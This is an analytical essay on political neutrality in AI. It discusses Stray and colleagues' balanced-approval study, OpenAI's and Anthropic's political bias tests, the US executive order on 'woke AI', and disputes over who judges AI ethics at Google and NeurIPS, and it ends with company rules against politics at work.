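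Stray rejected a simpler standard, under which AI would never change anyone's political views. In an experiment he describes, talking with language models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model to have no such effect, but it might learn to leave out any fact that could change a person's mind. Stray thinks people should change their minds when they hear a better argument. He would call a model neutral if both sides could trust it, even if it didn't affect them equally.

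Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the standard on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they adapted ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. They collected eight answers to each of the 200 prompts. Five were the default answers of models from different companies. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

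The team recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant gave their position on four randomly chosen issues and read one AI answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.6 is an average level of agreement and does not mean that 60% of people approved.

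| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

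On average, four of the five models' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. Grok's pleased both sides almost equally, but people on both sides liked other answers more, and Grok's reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue in 20. Most models' defaults pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech. Grok's leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

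The balanced answers did best by Stray's standard on 60% of the issues. Conservative approval rose from 0.60 for GPT's default answers to 0.68 for the balanced ones, while liberal approval fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. A developer can therefore remove most of a model's measured lean with a short instruction. Stray and colleagues did not try the instruction on the other four models, and some participants may have liked the balanced answers partly because they were short.

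People also approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that took their own side, with average approval only about 0.06 lower among both liberals and conservatives. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police budgets. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote that there were not two sides to consider on school vouchers.

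These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to separate a product from its makers' politics. People who disagree about a policy can often agree that an answer treats it well, and on each of the 20 issues at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. But the participants judged only single answers to questions about current policy, and a chatbot that satisfies both sides in one reply could still steer someone over a long conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also all released newer models since the study.

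### When one side has its facts wrong

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, asking, for example, whether people favoured a carbon tax rather than whether the climate was changing. Their standard, maximum equal approval, could go wrong on questions of fact. Suppose one group believes that a vaccine causes autism, and good studies have found that it does not. An answer that plainly reports the studies' finding might win approval from 90% of one side and 20% of the other. An answer saying that scientists are divided might get 55% from both. The standard would select the second answer, even though it is false.

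They reply that readers object to misleading arguments, so an answer that misled people would lose approval from the side it wronged. They also think most real controversies involve values as well as facts, including disagreements about which sources to trust. They leave the question of whether their standard favours accurate answers to future research. The reply is plausible when each side knows enough to spot the other's errors. It is weaker when both sides like the error or the evidence is too technical for most readers. Weber wanted teachers to confront every party with inconvenient facts, and training a model only to win approval would make it less likely to do that.

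A developer could require answers to be accurate and use approval only to choose among the accurate ones. Someone would then have to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Fisher and colleagues say "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is hard to classify, because people may disagree about whether it calls for a direct answer or a range of views. Scientists can say how strong the evidence is, but how strong it must be before a chatbot stops mentioning dissenters depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner made the same argument about accepting any hypothesis.

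### Who picks the sides

The researchers also chose the issues and divided people into two sides by their answer to one question per issue. On abortion, one side wanted it legal in all or most cases and the other wanted it illegal in all or most cases. This puts someone who would allow abortion until birth on the same side as someone who would allow it only in the first three months. In the hiring example, a researcher could compare supporters and opponents of equal interview rates, members of group A and group B, or employers and applicants. An answer that satisfied both sides of one pair might not satisfy both sides of another.

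The sides in a political disagreement need not be parties. Positions on trade unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal–conservative divide in the data, and many participants mixed liberal and conservative answers. A test that measured only whether Democrats and Republicans approved would have missed some of these disagreements.

Stray and colleagues suggest using a statistical method to identify sides instead of choosing them by hand. The method could sort n people into k groups by their opinions and guarantee representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. Raising k from two to ten would extend this guarantee from views shared by half the population to views shared by a tenth, but it would also make answers longer. Someone still has to choose k and the population, and polling Americans would produce different sides on gun control than polling the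 whole world.

Another objection, from the left, is that treating two sides equally may preserve an injustice if one has much more power, as Green argued about neutrality in general. Stray and colleagues answer that their standard gives small groups more weight than their size alone would, that favouring the weaker side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They accept that equal approval may not always be right. They also see good reasons for some AI systems to be advocates, and ask only that some widely trusted neutral ones exist too.

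### The companies' own tests

Developers usually have other AI models grade the answers, which is much cheaper than surveying thousands of people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On border policy, for instance, one question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization" and another includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

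A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It penalises answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify the user's anger, present political opinions as the model's own, cover one side more fully, or refuse to engage without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

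OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to users show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all replies, including those about recipes and computer code. If 1% of replies concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that one political reply in a hundred was biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans', and a grader compares the two replies. The main measure is whether the model helps equally well with both requests, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The test also measures how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

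The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the testers ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' standing instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says that such instructions can noticeably change the results. By April 2026 its newer models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). With so many models this close to the maximum, the test is no longer much use for telling which of them is more even-handed.

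Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded some of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the graders are consistent, but models trained on similar text may share a political lean and miss the same faults. The two graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

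Both companies made value choices when they designed their tests. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the major American parties, so questions that those parties ignore are less likely to appear. Its test penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, which requires someone to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. The test also counts unjustified refusals as bias, whereas Fisher and colleagues list refusal as a way of being neutral.

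In Anthropic's test, a model scores well if its replies to opposing requests are equally strong. This suits a dispute about values, but if the evidence favours one side, a model can make the replies equal only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks for accuracy, and for several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", so someone must again judge when a consensus exists. The test also gives every topic equal weight, so a model that is unfair about a few very important issues can still score well.

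Llama did poorly in both Anthropic's test and Stray's study, but Grok's results show how much the choice of standard matters. An earlier version of Grok came second in Anthropic's test, while in Stray's study people on both sides preferred other models' answers. Neither company asked people from opposing political groups whether they found the answers fair. Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and it published its questions and grading instructions so that others could dispute them. This lets critics find the choices Anthropic made, though it doesn't make those choices neutral.

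### The executive order on "woke AI"

Companies now have a commercial reason to pass tests like these. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Stray and colleagues describe as requiring "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. The order cites a model, obviously Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in pictures.

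The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that a model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

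In December 2025 guidance, the White House's budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts for language models and to ask sellers for documents such as acceptable use policies and technical descriptions of the model. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. If a seller breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, an agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system.

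The order legally applies only to what the government buys. A company can sell a model with any political slant to private customers, and a later president could revoke the order. It probably also affects the models sold to private customers, since training a separate model for the government is expensive. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about even-handedness to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and Stray and colleagues report that companies responded to the order by adjusting their models to do well on neutrality tests.

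Supporters of the order have a good case that a government should not buy partisan software. People of every party pay for it, and a benefits official who asks a model to summarise the law should get the same summary whoever wins the next election. The philosophical case for neutrality applies directly to a government, though less well to companies. The order also leaves room for developers who hold political views, because they can meet part of the second principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, which resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

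The main objection is that the government has defined neutrality in a way that favours one side. The order names only one dogma, which the president's party opposes. Its description of DEI in AI includes discrimination and the distortion of facts about race and sex, which people across the political spectrum would condemn. But it also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and disagree about how much they explain. A model asked why hospital software underestimated the needs of black patients might have to discuss these concepts to answer truthfully, so the order's two principles can conflict. An order that named only nationalism or free-market economics as a dogma would be open to the same objection from the right.

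The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate software it isn't buying for itself. Fisher and colleagues note that rules about how companies moderate content may violate the amendment. The government has more freedom when it chooses its own software than when it regulates everyone's, but that freedom becomes harder to justify if it uses contracts to change what the public reads.

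Agencies can apply the second principle by requiring only disclosure, which lets their staff judge a model's leanings for themselves without an official list of dogmas. But an agency that rejects models for particular answers has to decide which answers are ideological, and its officials work for a president who has already named an example.

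## Two disputes over who may judge AI ethics: Google's council and NeurIPS

Officials who decide whether a model is ideological have political views, and so does anyone a company or conference asks to judge AI ethics. In 2019 Google employees objected to a conservative on their company's new advisory council. The next year a computer scientist objected to ethics review at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, because he expected the reviewers to enforce left-wing opinions.

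### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote for the company that the council would consider difficult issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

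Five members were academics, including Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, and Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and psychology. The others were William Burns, a former diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation. Google (2019) described the foundation as a conservative think tank that promotes limited government and traditional American values.

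Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published a letter asking Google to remove James. By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). In the end 2,476 employees signed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), and Common Dreams (2019) counted more than 300 outside supporters. Google's parent company had roughly 100,000 employees, so about one in forty signed, and the views of the rest are unknown.

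On 4 April Google ended the council, which had never met. The company said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

### The employees' argument

The letter's main argument rests on the claim that AI's potential harms "are not evenly distributed" and follow older patterns of discrimination. AFP's *Google workers want ultra-conservative off AI council* (2019) quotes its examples, which include systems that fail to recognise trans people and systems that help police profile immigrants. James had opposed legal protection for some of the same groups. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, reports that the letter cited her tweets against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. The employees thought a council on responsible AI should protect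 these groups, so they concluded that her presence contradicted its purpose. They wanted Google to put people from vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions instead.

They also argued that by appointing James, Google endorsed her views as worth considering. According to Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019), someone at Google had defended the choice as "diversity of thought", and the employees called this a "weaponization of the language of diversity" in their letter. Their interpretation of the appointment was natural because Google had said it was honoured to announce the council's members, although a person can be given a role in judging, as jurors are, without having their opinions endorsed.

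James denied the charges. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) wrote that she had joined the council to offer a conservative perspective and to test her thinking against people who might disagree. She said she accepted every member of the human family unconditionally. The hostility at Google reminded her of 1961, when she was 12 and one of about two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia. White pupils there stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs.

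Her reply does not fully answer the letter, because a person can accept trans people as fellow human beings and still oppose laws that protect them. But the letter also does not show how she would have advised Google. An opponent of the Equality Act may object to the government imposing its rules on churches and schools, yet still want facial recognition to work equally well for everyone. Someone who believes in limited government may also dislike police surveillance. The employees' argument is strongest on questions where her known opinions would directly affect her advice, such as whether a product should sort people by gender.

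### Bryson's defence of the council

Bryson refused to resign. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, she says the council was going to spend a whole day of its first meeting "stress testing" a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. Google told her it had looked for people who knew things its staff did not, differed widely from one another, and would criticise the company forcefully but also listen and change their minds. If Google chose well, a member most of its employees disagreed with could be especially useful, because she might notice problems they had missed.

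Bryson also rejected the common description of the council as an ethics board. She said that Google never meant it to control the company and that its members did not all need to know about ethics. In her view, everyone would be less safe without the meeting, including the disadvantaged communities in whose name people had attacked the council.

Her claim about safety depends on whether the council would have found faults in the policy and whether Google would have corrected them. Bryson thought its members might have reached a consensus, but nobody can check this now. Google could also have looked for a conservative critic with a different record. In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that James later faced criticism from conservatives and allies of Donald Trump. She also noted that Heritage replaced James with Kevin Roberts, who led it when it wrote Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump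 administration. This suggests James was not at the far right of her movement, but it does not address the employees' complaint about her views on trans people.

### Did the council have any power?

Other critics thought the council would have achieved little whoever sat on it. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, treat it as a symbolic ethics office, which is one form of ethics washing. The council's members were unpaid, and Google's developers were free to ignore their advice. Biddle and colleagues draw on a theory that a unit has power within an organisation if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central to the work of other units. Removing such a unit causes serious disruption. Google closed its council after nine days, and nothing suggests that this delayed any product.

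MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected similar complaints from experts. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, said such a council must be able to refuse projects. Irina Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change how a company develops products. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with only one lawyer.

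If these critics are right, both sides exaggerated the safety stakes, since James could have done little direct harm and the public lost little when the council closed. The employees' argument about endorsement is unaffected, because an appointment can make someone's opinions seem respectable even if the post has no power. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have created the council partly to appease its critics on the right, noting that Google's chief executive met President Trump at about the same time. This evidence is only circumstantial, but a company that picks advisers to please politicians has already let politics into its ethics work, whatever the advisers say.

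Jake Metcalf, who studied "ethics owners" in technology companies, pointed out that companies use "ethics" to mean both the routine work of finding and reducing a product's bad effects and the work of judging how to order society justly. A council that does the routine work needs members with varied knowledge, and their politics may matter little. A council that judges how to order society is choosing between political positions, so people understandably care who its members are. Google never explained which kind of council it wanted.

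### NeurIPS and the charge of an ideological test

NeurIPS had more power over the people it judged, since a paper there can make a young researcher's career. In 2020 the conference began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. It promised not to reject a paper solely because of this statement, but its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) calls this a conflict that invited confusion. The two rules are compatible, since a reviewer might forgive a poor statement and still object to the research, but authors could easily miss the distinction.

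Technical reviewers at NeurIPS could flag a paper for ethical concerns. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Iason Gabriel, the philosopher who had argued against building a single moral theory into AI, chaired this pilot ethics review.

That December, Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, called the rejections alarming. According to GeekWire, he asked on Twitter how the conference would guard against ideological bias and why it was policing the ethics of technical papers at all. In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture*, he said the policy used "ideological litmus tests". His best evidence was the call for papers, which allowed the conference to reject work that would "create or reinforce unfair bias". Informed people disagree about which biases are unfair, so a reviewer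 who enforces this rule has to take a side. Domingos thought the rule against papers whose main purpose is to cause injury was less controversial.

He also made a broader argument in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020). He argued that machine-learning algorithms are formulas with no information about race or gender, so they cannot be prejudiced, and "debiasing" them therefore means adding bias. His example was a credit-scoring system that rejects better qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of men and women.

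This argument is weaker than his point about the rule. Domingos admits that data can be biased, and a formula fitted to biased data will usually reproduce the bias. That bias can sometimes be reduced without favouring a group, as predicting health instead of cost would have done in the hospital software. His description does fit the second interview list in the hiring example, which gives up some predicted performance for equal chances. An ethics reviewer would have to work out which case a paper resembles.

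### The replies, and how the quarrel went

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Accenture's work on responsible AI, replied that Domingos lacked skills in qualitative research and underestimated its rigour. Nathan Colaner, who teaches AI ethics at Seattle University, told GeekWire that there was no legitimate debate about whether algorithms are neutral, though he thought it unclear whether they are more biased than people. The leaders of Domingos's former department said that possible harm does not always outweigh the value of research, but that every researcher should consider the harm.

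These are good reasons to think about ethics when reviewing papers, but they do not answer Domingos's question about the reviewers' own politics. Careful interviews might reveal that a system frightens benefit claimants, for example, but somebody still has to weigh their fear against the money the system saves. In *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow accepted that a conference may have legitimate grounds to reject a paper, such as a breach of professional ethics, but he saw a fine line between this and rejecting papers because people dislike their results or questions. He had not seen the process, so he could not tell what had happened to the rejected papers.

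In *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli explain the quarrel as a clash between two outlooks. "Atomists" see themselves as puzzle-solvers and leave policymakers to decide how to use the results. "Holists" see themselves as stewards with a duty to warn the public, because they understand the technology better. Atomists worry about dogma, citing the influence of Marxist philosophy on Soviet science, while holists worry about unaccountable experts controlling people's behaviour. Greene and colleagues disclose that one of them is mostly an atomist, one mostly a holist and one in between, which may be why they treat both outlooks fairly.

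Their scheme groups beliefs that people can hold separately. Domingos complained that his opponents mistook his objection to politicised AI for a denial that ethics matters. A person can also reject the value-free ideal and still doubt that a conference should turn away papers over a disputed idea of fairness.

The argument soon became personal and spread to the conference's earlier name change from NIPS. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at the chip company NVIDIA, had led a petition for that change. Domingos says that she published a list of people to "cancel" merely for following him or liking his posts, and that she called him a racist and a misogynist. His former department accused him of belittling people and condemned his use of the word "deranged". Anandkumar apologised publicly and closed her Twitter account, partly, she said, for her own safety.

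Domingos says he has no doubt that her employer forced the apology, but offers no direct evidence. He describes approvingly how customers and investors pressed the company to restrain her, and advises his readers to "mock them mercilessly". By his own account, he suffered no formal professional consequences. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was essential to consider the ethics of AI research, but found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks.

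### How many papers NeurIPS rejected

In 2020 NeurIPS sent 13 of its more than 9,000 submissions to ethics reviewers. It rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

In 2021 the conference reviewed the ethics of every flagged paper, however weak its science. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time, and accepted eight others after they met conditions. It also rejected a paper from a separate track for datasets, partly for ethical reasons. In 2022 the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional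 acceptance for four dataset papers but left the final decision to the chairs of that track, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022).

Many of the problems had little to do with party politics. Authors had used datasets that their creators had withdrawn, for instance, or collected personal information without consent. But Bengio and colleagues also list papers that uncritically emphasise "explicitly harmful applications, such as police profiling". Some supporters of the police would dispute that police profiling is explicitly harmful.

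Ethics review may also have a larger effect than rejections show, because researchers can avoid subjects they expect to cause trouble. In 2021 the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all papers, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. The flags did not necessarily cause these differences, since some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

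A better reason for concern is how much depended on who did the reviewing. Based on figures from Bengio and colleagues, two ethics reviewers of the same paper both saw an ethical issue in 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in about 26%. Their kappa was roughly 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The conference also gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, so whether a paper faced an ethics review depended heavily on luck.

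Fairness has since become a more common reason for a flag. The share of flagged main-track papers that raised concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness rose from 13% in 2022 to 31% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) says the rate nearly tripled, which is slightly too high because the organisers divided the 2023 figures by the 2022 total. Part of the rise probably comes from a new form that made reviewers name at least one area of concern, whereas many had named none in 2022.

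The rules are now less demanding for authors. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory impact section with a checklist, which still asks about negative effects, as *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) notes. By 2025 NeurIPS was telling authors that they did not need a section titled "broader impacts". They must complete the checklist, which also covers research ethics and reproducibility, and NeurIPS rejects papers without it before review. NeurIPS also continues to run ethics reviews, and for 2026 it asked volunteers to review up to five papers each, most of them in two weeks in July.

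### Would a politically mixed panel judge more fairly?

Critics in both disputes feared that people with the wrong politics would judge AI, but they proposed different remedies. The Google employees wanted to remove a conservative from the council and bring in people whom AI might harm. Domingos mainly wanted NeurIPS to stop judging ethics. Bryson wanted to bring together people who disagree.

Some evidence supports her approach. She later linked to *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, a 2019 study in which Feng Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles were better when their editors were a balanced mix of left-leaning and right-leaning people than when they were politically alike. This held for articles on science as well as politics. But Wikipedia's editors have detailed rules for settling disputes, and people agree more readily about what makes a good encyclopaedia article than about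 what is just.

A mixed pool of reviewers also makes it more likely that someone will question a common assumption. NeurIPS usually assigned two ethics reviewers to a paper. If 90% of the pool shares an assumption, both reviewers will share it in 81% of randomly chosen pairs. If 70% of the pool shares it, the figure falls to 49%. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, although only 34 papers were flagged for those concerns. A pool with such similar interests may well share assumptions too, although expertise does not reveal anyone's politics.

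Party differences are only one source of disagreement. A panel of four Democrats and four Republicans could still overlook how a face-recognition system fails trans people if none of its members is trans. Google could have kept James and added people from the groups the letter named. That would have tested its policy more thoroughly, but a trans member might then have had to sit through debates about their own rights, a burden James would not have shared.

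Neither dispute shows how a panel's politics changes its verdicts, because Google's council never reached a verdict and NeurIPS has not published its reviewers' politics. Both cases are also well known because people got angry, and a mixed panel that works quietly attracts little attention. NeurIPS could learn more by asking its ethics reviewers about their politics in confidence. If reviewers with opposite politics disagreed about papers no more often than reviewers with similar politics, Domingos's fear would look exaggerated. If they disagreed much more often, the conference would have a good reason to pair reviewers whose politics differ.

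### Views that disqualify a judge

Almost everyone would exclude some people from judging AI ethics. A person who thinks that harm to immigrants does not matter cannot weigh it against a product's benefits, just as a judge who despises a defendant cannot try that defendant fairly. American judges must step aside if they are prejudiced against one of the parties, but not for having opinions about the law. The Supreme Court said in 2002 that it would be virtually impossible to find a judge who had no such opinions.

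The employees and James disagreed about which of these descriptions fitted her. An organiser told MIT Technology Review that James was more than a conservative voice and accused her of denying that trans people exist. If that was true, she could hardly have judged whether a system served them well. Opposition to the Equality Act is a much weaker reason to exclude someone. Only eight Republicans voted for the bill when the House of Representatives passed it in May 2019. A company that excluded everyone who opposed the bill would exclude nearly every Republican in the House, and could no longer claim its ethics advice was independent of party.

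Gregory suggested relying on international human rights law and excluding anyone with a record of discrimination or abuse. This has the advantage of using a standard from outside the company. But people would still disagree about whether campaigning against an anti-discrimination law is discriminatory, and the answer would probably depend on the politics of whoever decided.

Google could have asked candidates about specific cases before appointing anyone. It might have asked James whether the company should sell a face-recognition system that makes more mistakes about trans people, and what evidence would change her mind. NeurIPS could similarly ask a reviewer who wants to abolish the police whether any result could make a paper on crime forecasting acceptable. A candidate on either side who said that no evidence could change their mind would be unsuitable.

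## Company rules against politics at work and the dispute over Timnit Gebru

A company can only appoint or drop an outside adviser such as James, but it can restrict what its employees say at work and dismiss those who disobey. Several technology companies have used this power to keep politics out of the office. Their rules apply a version of the separation view, and employees who work on AI ethics have to follow them.

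### Coinbase's rule and its mission

The best-known rule of this kind came from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Employees there walked out in 2020 after the killing of George Floyd, and that September the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced in a blog post that the company would not take up political causes unrelated to its mission. He asked employees not to debate such causes or political candidates at work, and not to expect the company to represent their personal beliefs in public.

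*There is no such thing as 'apolitical culture'* (Hackett, 2020) quotes Armstrong calling activism "a distraction from our mission". He thought internal strife had made Google and Facebook less productive. He also pointed out that people who agree something is a problem may still disagree about the solution. These are arguments about managing a company, and someone who thinks all technology is political could accept them. They come closest to the version of the separation view that leaves value choices to company leadership, and Armstrong's concern for the owners' interests resembles Milton Friedman's.

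Employees who disliked the policy could leave with four months' pay, or six if they had worked there more than three years. Coinbase lost 60 of its 1,200 employees, or 5%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Armstrong said that people from under-represented groups had not left in disproportionate numbers, although *Politics and the Workplace*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, notes that John Russ, the highest-ranking Black executive, was among those who left.

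The 5% is a poor measure of how many people objected. Some of those who left may have been planning to go anyway and were glad of the money. Others may have hated the policy but stayed because they needed a visa or wanted to keep their share options in a company that went public seven months later.

Armstrong made an exception for politics that served the mission. He wrote that Coinbase might take a position on a bill about cryptocurrency, but not normally on one about health care or education. CoinDesk's *Coinbase's 'Mission' Violates the Spirit of Bitcoin* (2020) objected that he wanted to be apolitical about uncomfortable disruptions but political about Bitcoin's mission to disrupt the world. That mission is political in the broad sense because it concerns who should control money.

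Coinbase later used the exception on a large scale, becoming one of the biggest donors to Fairshake, a political committee that backs candidates friendly to cryptocurrency. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million to help a Republican, Bernie Moreno, defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who was sceptical of the industry. They also spent about $10 million on each of two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin.

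This record suggests that Coinbase's focus on its mission is roughly neutral between parties but not between political subjects. An employee who wanted Brown re-elected for his views on health care could not campaign for him at work, while the company's money helped to defeat him. Armstrong's defenders can reply that he promised focus, not neutrality, and that laws on cryptocurrency decide whether Coinbase has a business. The Kalven report similarly lets a university defend itself when society threatens free inquiry. But a company can't claim to stay out of politics if it makes exceptions whenever they help its business.

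Coinbase's rule would permit very different debates at an AI company. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Whether a hiring system gives two groups equal chances is a question about who benefits, so OpenAI's staff could argue freely about the two interview lists under that rule. The rule would exclude debates about abortion and gun control, but it offers little support to a manager who wants an ethics team to avoid contested questions about the company's own products.

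### Google's guidelines and the Nimbus protests

Google used to encourage its staff to debate almost anything on internal message boards, and the debates drew complaints from several sides. In 2017 the company fired James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo suggesting that biological differences partly explain why fewer women than men work in software. The next year many employees protested Project Maven, a military contract, and thousands walked out over how Google handled sexual harassment.

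In August 2019 Google published new community guidelines. HR Dive reports that a spokeswoman said they followed "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms". According to SHRM, an association for human resources managers, the guidelines told staff not to insult one another, make misleading comments about the company, or disrupt the workday with "a raging debate over politics". Engadget (2019) quotes a warning that others might attribute an employee's statements to Google regardless of the employee's intent. Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019) reports that Google also planned a tool for flagging posts and a team of moderators.

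The hardest test of these rules was the dispute over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, Google employees held sit-ins against the contract at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California.

Legal Newsline describes the Sunnyvale sit-in from a judge's later account. More than a dozen employees went to the open, empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. A few taped a banner inside its window telling him to drop Nimbus. When security asked the group to move to a common area on another floor, about ten left immediately. Five stayed and read out their demands on a livestream, and police arrested them that evening. Police also arrested four people in New York.

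Google fired 28 people the next day and more over the following week. The organisers said some of those fired had not taken part in the sit-ins, while Google said every one had been personally involved in disruptive activity.

On 18 April the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent all staff a memo, which Google published as *Building for our AI future*. Most of it was about reorganising the company, including moving Google's responsible AI researchers closer to the people building its models. At the end, Pichai reminded employees that Google was a business. He told them not to disrupt colleagues or make them feel unsafe, treat Google as a "personal platform", or argue at work about politics or other divisive subjects. *Google CEO's new memo on employee activism echoes progressive villain Coinbase* (Roberts, 2024) compared the memo with Armstrong's policy at Coinbase, which had drawn a wave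 of criticism four years earlier.

Pichai gave a reason that Armstrong had not, writing that Google has a duty to be "an objective and trusted provider of information" to users all over the world. This resembles Du Bois's argument that people will not trust researchers who seem to serve a cause. It is a better argument against a search engineer who wants to hide results for political reasons than against an employee who holds up a banner about a cloud contract, since the banner does not change search results.

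### Disruption, political talk and criticism of a product

Pichai's list combines objections that need different justifications. Suppose three analysts work on the fraud system for the benefits office. One blocks a meeting room door until the managers agree to raise the threshold. Another argues about immigration on the staff message board. The third writes a calm report saying the threshold will frighten sick people away from money they need.

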